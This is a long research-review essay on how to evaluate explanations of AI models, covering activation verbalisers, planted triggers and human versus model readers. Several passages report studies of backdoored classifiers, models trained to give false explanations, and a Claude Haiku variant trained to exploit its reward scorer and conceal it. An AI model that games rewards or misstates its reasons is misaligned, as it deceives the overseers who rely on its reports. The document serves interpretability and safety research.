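The researchers evaluated the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information to expect. One tested whether a description revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. Another asked classification questions about a text, and accuracy rose from 83% to 86% as they trained the system for Claude Opus 4.6. Performance improved during training on all three Claude models they tested.

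But they also say that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tasks. They used the scores only to compare their systems with one another, mainly at different stages of training. The evaluation works well for that purpose because it shows that later descriptions contain more of the expected information than earlier ones, but not that this information reflects what the target was doing with the text.

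Suppose a user mentions night shifts, scrubs and a patient, and the description calls the user a nurse. The target may have inferred the user's job, or it may have represented the three clues separately and the verbaliser combined them. The description gets a full score either way. Anthropic warns of the same problem with activation oracles, which are verbalisers that answer researchers' questions about activations. An oracle might infer that a user is Irish from clues that the target had represented but never combined. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) also says that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may simply be reconstructing the text.

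In one study, descriptions did beat the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Descriptions that only repeated parts of the text shouldn't have had this advantage. But the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text did contain the information, and Qwen3-8B had failed to report it. Comparisons with the input therefore depend on who reads it, and researchers should use the best reader they would have in practice.

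A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description explains the model either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes this score as the main criterion that users of these systems apply, but Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it tests the wrong thing, because a description only has to identify an activation to reconstruct it. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second says its purpose is to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. In the same way, a letter that says "income 30, debt 15, refused because she is 23" would lead a clerk to the right file as reliably as one that gives the true reason.

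Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The trend was noisy, though, and they tested only claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this leaves claims about what the model was doing untested.

Changing the activation and watching the output is a better test of such explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The reference to "rabbit" therefore seems to correspond to something that influenced the output.

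### Asking about causes instead of contents

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared verbalisation with the plain text on questions about the model's behaviour. They collected odd responses from language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names caused the mistake, which occurred only once in 30 attempts after they were changed to "a" and "b".

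They then asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always had the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few labelled components.

None of the three tools helped the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues measured the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also tested as predictors, did no better with the tools than without them.

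The tools' output usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Similarly, the applicant's copy contains the relevant facts but doesn't identify them as the reason. However, the predictors couldn't run their own experiments, and some effects may have been impossible to predict without one.

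### Planting a cause and looking for it

Karvonen and colleagues had to run several experiments to find the cause of each behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by training a model so that a feature they choose triggers a particular output, then testing whether people can identify that feature from an explanation. For example, they could train a lender's model to refuse every application that arrives on a Tuesday, then ask participants to choose the trigger from eight details in the file. An explanation that only copied the file would list all eight, so participants would have to guess.

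Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by mislabelling a small share of its training pictures. There were three kinds:

- Patches: a smiley emoji pasted onto any picture makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- Styles: a picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- Natural features: a picture that happens to contain a fork becomes "cicada".

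The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the natural features on 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to produce images that push the classifier towards the planted answer. The methods had no access to pictures containing the trigger. Ten surveys, each with 100 different people, asked participants to pick each trigger from eight options. Nine of the surveys covered one method each, and the tenth showed the images from all nine.

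Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but no single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. None worked for styles. Showing the images from all nine methods gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin. Every survey included images, so the study doesn't show how well people would have guessed from the answer options alone.

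A separate test used pictures that did contain a patch and measured how well the highlights from 16 saliency methods matched its position. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the classifier. Its output, like the copy, would be the same for any classifier. Without this baseline, highlights that only followed the shapes in the picture could have been mistaken for explanations.

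### Models that learn to give false reasons

*Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, tests false explanations directly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or violating a safety policy. Each case had ten fields, and each model learned a rule that used between one and four of them. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based entirely on fields the rule didn't use, and the rest learned no explanations.

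In one example, the model violates the policy because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The false explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of the case, so someone reading it could answer every question about those fields correctly and still be wrong about every reason for the decision.

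The readers in this study were language models, not people. They saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with its explanations or the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule they thought it was following. Zhong and colleagues measured how accurately that rule predicted the model's decisions on 90 new cases. They also gave each rule a field score, which combines the share of its fields that were relevant with the share of the relevant fields it included:

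field score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| What the reader had | Accuracy, truthful models | Field score, truthful models | Accuracy, untruthful models | Field score, untruthful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 60.1% | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 80.5% | 73.1% | 56.2% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 75.7% | 78.7% | 75.6% |

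True explanations helped and false ones did some harm. Their effects differed by 8.7 percentage points in accuracy but by 24.3 in field score, so asking which features mattered is a sensitive way to detect false explanations. Relevance patching, which attributes features using the model's internals, helped about equally whether or not the model's explanations were true.

Most other tools that used the models' internals gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that several tools gave to five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% in those of the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they point towards. Which field it was accounted for another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. These scores largely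 reflected what the case was about, regardless of what the model did with that information.

### Why planted causes may be too easy

Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's response, so real bugs may be harder to find than the triggers they planted.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest another reason. Activation oracles had done well on planted secrets, matching or beating the best earlier method on three of Anthropic's four tests. In one of these, a model gives hints about a secret word it must never say, and a good way to find the word is to look in the activations for a concept that doesn't appear in the conversation. The natural causes of a model's behavior are usually details of the conversation itself, so they don't stand out in this way. If a lender's model secretly refused people because of their star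 sign, "Leo" would stand out in an explanation because the application form doesn't ask for it, but "income" wouldn't, even if the model gave it far too much weight.

The verbaliser may also contain the secret already. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Automated investigators with access to the descriptions could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of this model, so some of the information may have come from what the verbaliser had already learned, as it did in Li and colleagues' reverse experiment. Anthropic's oracles avoided this problem because they had learned only from the original model, before it acquired any secrets.

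A loan study could avoid both problems by training two models to rely on different details that appear in every applicant's file. One model would use income and debt, and the other would use age. The researchers would select applicants whom both models refuse, and each participant would read one explanation and say which model it came from. If the explanation only copies the applicant's file, participants would be right half the time, because both models would produce the same copy. The same participants could also answer the usual questions about income and debt, which would show how often people who know the applicant's details still can't tell why the model refused the loan.

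## Whether user precision predicts other kinds of understanding

Few people want to know what income and debt a model used purely out of curiosity. A refused applicant wants to know whether a different application would succeed, and a clerk at the lender may have to decide whether to overrule the model. Both also need to know how far to trust their own reading of the explanation. A user-precision test would be more useful if people who did well on it also did well on these other tasks, but each of them takes something that correct input values don't supply:

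| Skill | Question about the loan | What it takes besides the applicant's values |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Would the model lend to someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 25? | Knowing how much each feature counts |
| Making a decision | Should the clerk overrule the refusal? | Judging whether the refusal makes sense, and bothering to read the explanation |
| Judging one's own understanding | How sure are you that the debt was above 10? | Noticing which answers were guesses |

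None of the studies below gave the same people both a user-precision test and a test of one of these other skills. They measured related abilities, such as naming the features that mattered or working out a hidden goal, so they are only indirect evidence about user precision.

User precision may predict other kinds of understanding when comparing people, but not when comparing explanations. Someone who is good with numbers will probably do well at both recovering inputs and predicting outputs, so the two scores may correlate across people. But the explanation with the highest user precision may not be the best one for predicting the model's outputs, and a lender choosing between two letters needs to know whether it is.

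### Predicting the model's output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested 64 people on a network that detects objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. They listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to, then predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

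The maps changed what people noticed. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. The rest were general properties such as colour or image quality. But people with maps predicted the output correctly only 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without them, a gain over control of 0.12.

Even 60.7% is lower than the 71% that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that didn't contain it. Participants apparently expected the network's answers to match what they saw in the photographs. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

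The 83.9% is also weak evidence that people recovered anything about the input. They could see the photographs, and the researchers didn't check whether the network relied on the ears and legs that people named. The figure mainly shows that people paid attention to what the maps highlighted.

The researchers suggest several reasons why people can notice a feature and still fail to predict the network's output. A map shows which pixels mattered in one photograph. To use it on another, people have to recognise the same feature at a different angle or size and guess how much the network's score would fall without it. They also have to allow for properties such as contrast, which a map can't highlight because they don't belong to any particular pixels.

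This step is much easier with the loan model. Someone who works out that an income of 30 lowered the applicant's score by two points and a debt of 15 lowered it by one can assume that the effects are proportional. An income of 50 would then add two points and a debt of 25 would subtract three, so the model would also refuse an applicant with both. User precision may therefore be a better guide to how well people can predict simple models than complicated ones.

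*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how accurate an explanation must be to help people predict an AI's output. Participants saw a jagged curve with one part highlighted and predicted whether an AI would classify it as A or B. A peak in the right place meant A and a valley there meant B, but the curve had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to know where to look.

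The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew exactly where the deciding shape was. They moved the highlighting sideways until 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that shape. Each of the 200 participants saw only one of these levels. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it:

| Correctness of the highlighting | Right predictions | Effect size compared with 100% | People who named the AI's rule |
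|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. Reducing correctness from 100% to 85% had an inconclusive effect on accuracy, since the data fit anything from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Reducing correctness from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy significantly (*d* = −0.51). Reducing it further to 55% made little additional difference (*d* = −0.15), and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall in accuracy of ten points or more.

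A user-precision test could easily miss this loss. Suppose the researchers had hidden the curve, shown only the highlighting, and asked which fifth of the curve contained the deciding shape. At 70% correctness, the highlighting is off by only 9 of the curve's 200 points, so someone who picked the fifth containing its centre would be right about 80% of the time. But people who saw this highlighting predicted the AI's decisions only slightly better than chance. The test would have to ask about much smaller sections of the curve to detect the problem.

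Some people also predicted well without being able to say how the AI worked. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of these 23 named peaks and valleys as the rule. Nine named something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned something they couldn't put into words. Of the 14 participants who named the rule with this highlighting, 12 predicted well.

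Many others stayed near chance even though the highlighting was perfect. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve, when asked about the rule. They might have passed a test of which areas the AI used, but knowing the areas didn't tell them which feature the AI was detecting there. Every group saw highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether the less accurate versions misled people or just didn't help.

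### Making decisions with the explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's decisions to making decisions with its help. Both experiments used 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time.

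In the prediction experiment, participants learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, they saw the AI's recommendation and judged the meal themselves. Participants saw two types of explanation, one in each half of the session. One type showed four meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

People trusted and preferred the similar meals in the prediction experiment and the ingredient lists in the decision experiment. In the decision experiment, however, they were better at recognising the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that tests like the prediction task can be misleading about real decisions.

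But the reversal they emphasise is in people's ratings. The explanation that people favoured in the prediction experiment was also the one that helped them catch mistakes in the decision experiment. These results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against prediction tests. They are even weaker evidence about user precision, which neither experiment measured.

Their argument about attention does apply to user precision. A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, but someone making a decision can ignore it. People taking a user-precision test have even more reason to study it, because it is their only source of facts about the case. A clerk with fifty refusals to check has all the applications and may never look at the attributions, so a high user-precision score could greatly overstate how much the clerk learns from them. The overstatement is probably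 smaller for a refused applicant who has only her letter.

User precision should best predict other kinds of understanding when the decision depends on the input values themselves, as it does for the applicant whose income the clerk mistyped. Researchers could test this by giving each person a set of invented financial details to treat as their own, putting a mistake in some of the lender's files, and counting how many people spot it with each type of letter.

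Researchers should ask user-precision questions after participants have made all their decisions, or put the questions to a separate group. Asking "What was the applicant's income?" just before a decision could make participants put in more effort than usual. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud while deciding had this effect on participants in their in-person study.

### Judging one's own understanding

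People's ratings of explanations are often a poor guide to what they have learned, though a survey is much easier to run than a test with right and wrong answers. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, described earlier, 100 people judged agents that played the video game *Ms. Pacman*. Each agent had learned one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. As in a user-precision test, people had to infer something hidden, but here it was the agent's goal rather than an input feature.

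| Explanation | Goals identified | Average rating for helping people understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. They gave their lowest rating to the expected rewards, which had the second-highest accuracy.

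People's confidence in an answer predicted whether it was right only with the video, the explanation that worked best. With the video, they were right 31% of the time when "unconfident" and 60% when "very confident". With the description of the next action, the figures were 29% and 21%.

Baer and colleagues found something similar. With fully correct highlighting, people who rated the explanations more highly tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. At the other three levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. In the group with 55% correctness, 37% of people still agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlighting.

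Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If everyone had guessed on all 20 curves, their scores would still have had a spread of about 11 percentage points. The actual spread was 13 points at both 70% and 55% correctness, so there was hardly any real difference in skill for the ratings to reflect. The group with 85% correctness is better evidence because its scores had a spread of 18 points and some people predicted very well. Most of its ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

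In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the chess study mentioned earlier, an assistant recommended the best move whenever participants made a wrong one during practice. One group also got a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another got an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got none.

All three groups then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored them on speed and number of moves. The average score was 0.129 after useful reasons, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty reasons was statistically significant. The group with empty reasons had done best in practice, so a study that measured only practice performance would have ranked empty reasons above useful ones.

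Neither satisfaction nor ratings of how well the assistant explained things differed significantly between the groups. With only about 30 people in each group, the survey could have missed a modest difference, but the explanation ratings were slightly lower for the useful reasons. This evidence is also indirect, because the puzzles measured how well people played chess, not what they knew about the assistant.

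People can also give high ratings to explanations that hide a problem. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. In a loan study, people might likewise report more satisfaction with a letter that leaves out an embarrassing reason for the refusal.

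### Automatic scores and human scores

Researchers often score explanations by computer instead of testing them with people. Biessmann and Refiano checked one such measure against people's answers in their study of masked faces, described earlier. That study was closer to a user-precision test than most of the studies above.

People named the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation, less accurately with layer-wise relevance propagation, and least accurately with the plain gradient, the simplest of the three explanation methods. The emotion-recognition model's accuracy on the same photographs didn't rank the methods consistently, and with some amounts of masking it was highest for the plain gradient. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic measures like this don't reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

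However, the model was probably too inaccurate to rank the methods. It correctly labelled about 59% of the unmasked photographs in the full set, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 61%. A more accurate model might have separated the methods more clearly, and perhaps its ranking would have matched people's.

Even then, the two measures could disagree, because people do well when the visible pixels show something they recognise, such as a smile, while the model does well when they show whatever it relies on. A method that always revealed the mouth could score best on the human test without being faithful to the model. Its high score would then reflect people's knowledge of faces, much as people can guess a refused applicant's income from what they know about lending.

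Guided backpropagation also seemed to make people give the same wrong answer as the model more often. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations make people follow a model's mistakes. But participants never saw the model's answer, and they chose "I don't know" less often with this method, so they may have shared more of the model's mistakes only because they gave more answers.

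### Language models as substitute readers

Researchers increasingly use language models as readers, because a model can read thousands of explanations in the time it takes to recruit one participant. In the Hong and Roth study described earlier, explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting a model's answers by only 2 percentage points, but they raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for the weaker of two model judges and about 15 for the stronger one.

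Some of this gap comes from the format, because the judges could decline to answer while people had to guess. GPT-3.5 gained mainly by answering more often. People guessing without an explanation would still have been right about half the time, which left them less room to improve. A fair comparison would give judges and people the same options.

The judge also gave the same yes/no answer as people only about 60% of the time. This is close to the 57% agreement we would expect if people are right 61% of the time, a judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. To interpret the 60%, researchers would also need to know how often two people agree.

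People's written reasons show the kind of mistake that a judge substituting for them would have to reproduce. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A judge could match people's average accuracy without ever being misled by such details.

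In a later study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that a model wrote itself with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer. These are the average gains across the three models:

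| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| The most important sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| The most important sentence and word, in a fixed template | 8.6 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 3.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten more fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
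| The most important word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |

This ranking differs from the one in their earlier study, where justifications written after the answer helped the judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. In this study, step-by-step reasoning helped six times as much as the justifications. The tasks were different, so both results may be right, but neither gives a general ranking of the two types of explanation, even for model readers.

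Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning also had little to do with which model wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.2. The reasoning evidently helped the judge understand the passage, which is useful for predicting any model that reads it. Only the remaining 6 points or so seem specific to Llama.

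Hong and Roth also tried a second automatic test, in which they trained a small model to imitate the answers of the model being explained, with or without its explanations. The two tests agreed well about step-by-step reasoning but poorly about attributions written from templates. They can't both be good substitutes for human readers of those attributions, and the study had no human readers to show which was closer. Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is an open question how well a model's predictions match human understanding.

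The reader's ability can determine whether an explanation helps or harms. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, using reports of experiments that had tested its causes. Five other language models, from Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. Explanations from before the training did not affect their accuracy, while those from after it made the weak readers more accurate and the strong ones less accurate.

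The trained models gave specific, confident reasons that were often wrong. In a separate test, users asked whether somebody had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The smaller trained model's explanations attributed its answer to this opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Weak readers could gain from such explanations because they understood little of the conversation without them. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation, so believing a false reason could harm their predictions more.

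A researcher would have approved the training after testing it only with a weak reader, but rejected it after testing it only with a strong one. It isn't clear which reader better predicts the training's effect on people. A weak model may be a poor substitute for a layperson because the two can make different mistakes. A loan applicant may know far more about household debt than a small model but be much worse at reading signed numbers.

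The pattern might also be different for loans. Karvonen and colleagues note that Mayne and colleagues found models' explanations did help readers predict the models' behaviour when the inputs were structured tables. Such tables resemble a lender's files more than open-ended conversations do. But we can't tell from those results how a refused applicant would read her letter, either.

### What a substitute would have to match

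Before a model's score can replace a human score in a user-precision study, the model would have to match people in several ways on the same questions:

- Its score without the explanation should be similar. A model that knows how common low incomes are among refused applicants starts from a different baseline.
- Each explanation should change its score in the same direction as people's, and by about the same amount.
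- It should choose the same wrong answers. If people take "debt −1" to mean a small debt, the model should too.
- It should choose "cannot tell" about as often, and on the same questions. People often answer questions that an explanation can't settle, and a cautious model would hide this.

Average scores alone don't show whether a model can stand in for people. Suppose people get 50% of the debt questions right when the letter says "debt −1", and 80% when it says "your debt lowered your score because it was above average". A strong model might get 98% right with both letters, which would suggest that the wording doesn't matter. A weaker model might match people's scores on both letters for the wrong reason, for instance because it ignores the numbers in short explanations. Its score on a third letter could then be very different from theirs.

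Researchers can check for this by testing people and the model on several types of explanation, but using only some of those types to choose the model and its instructions. If the model also predicts people's answers on the remaining types, and agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, it could probably be trusted with similar explanations. A lender could then use it to compare many drafts of a letter and test the best few on people.

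A strong model that fails the check can still help find letters that lack the necessary information. It scores closer to an ideal reader than to a typical applicant, so if it can't work out the income band from a letter, few applicants will.

The result of checking whether a model can substitute for human readers applies only to that model. A newer version may read explanations better and stop making the mistakes that people make, which would make it a worse substitute.
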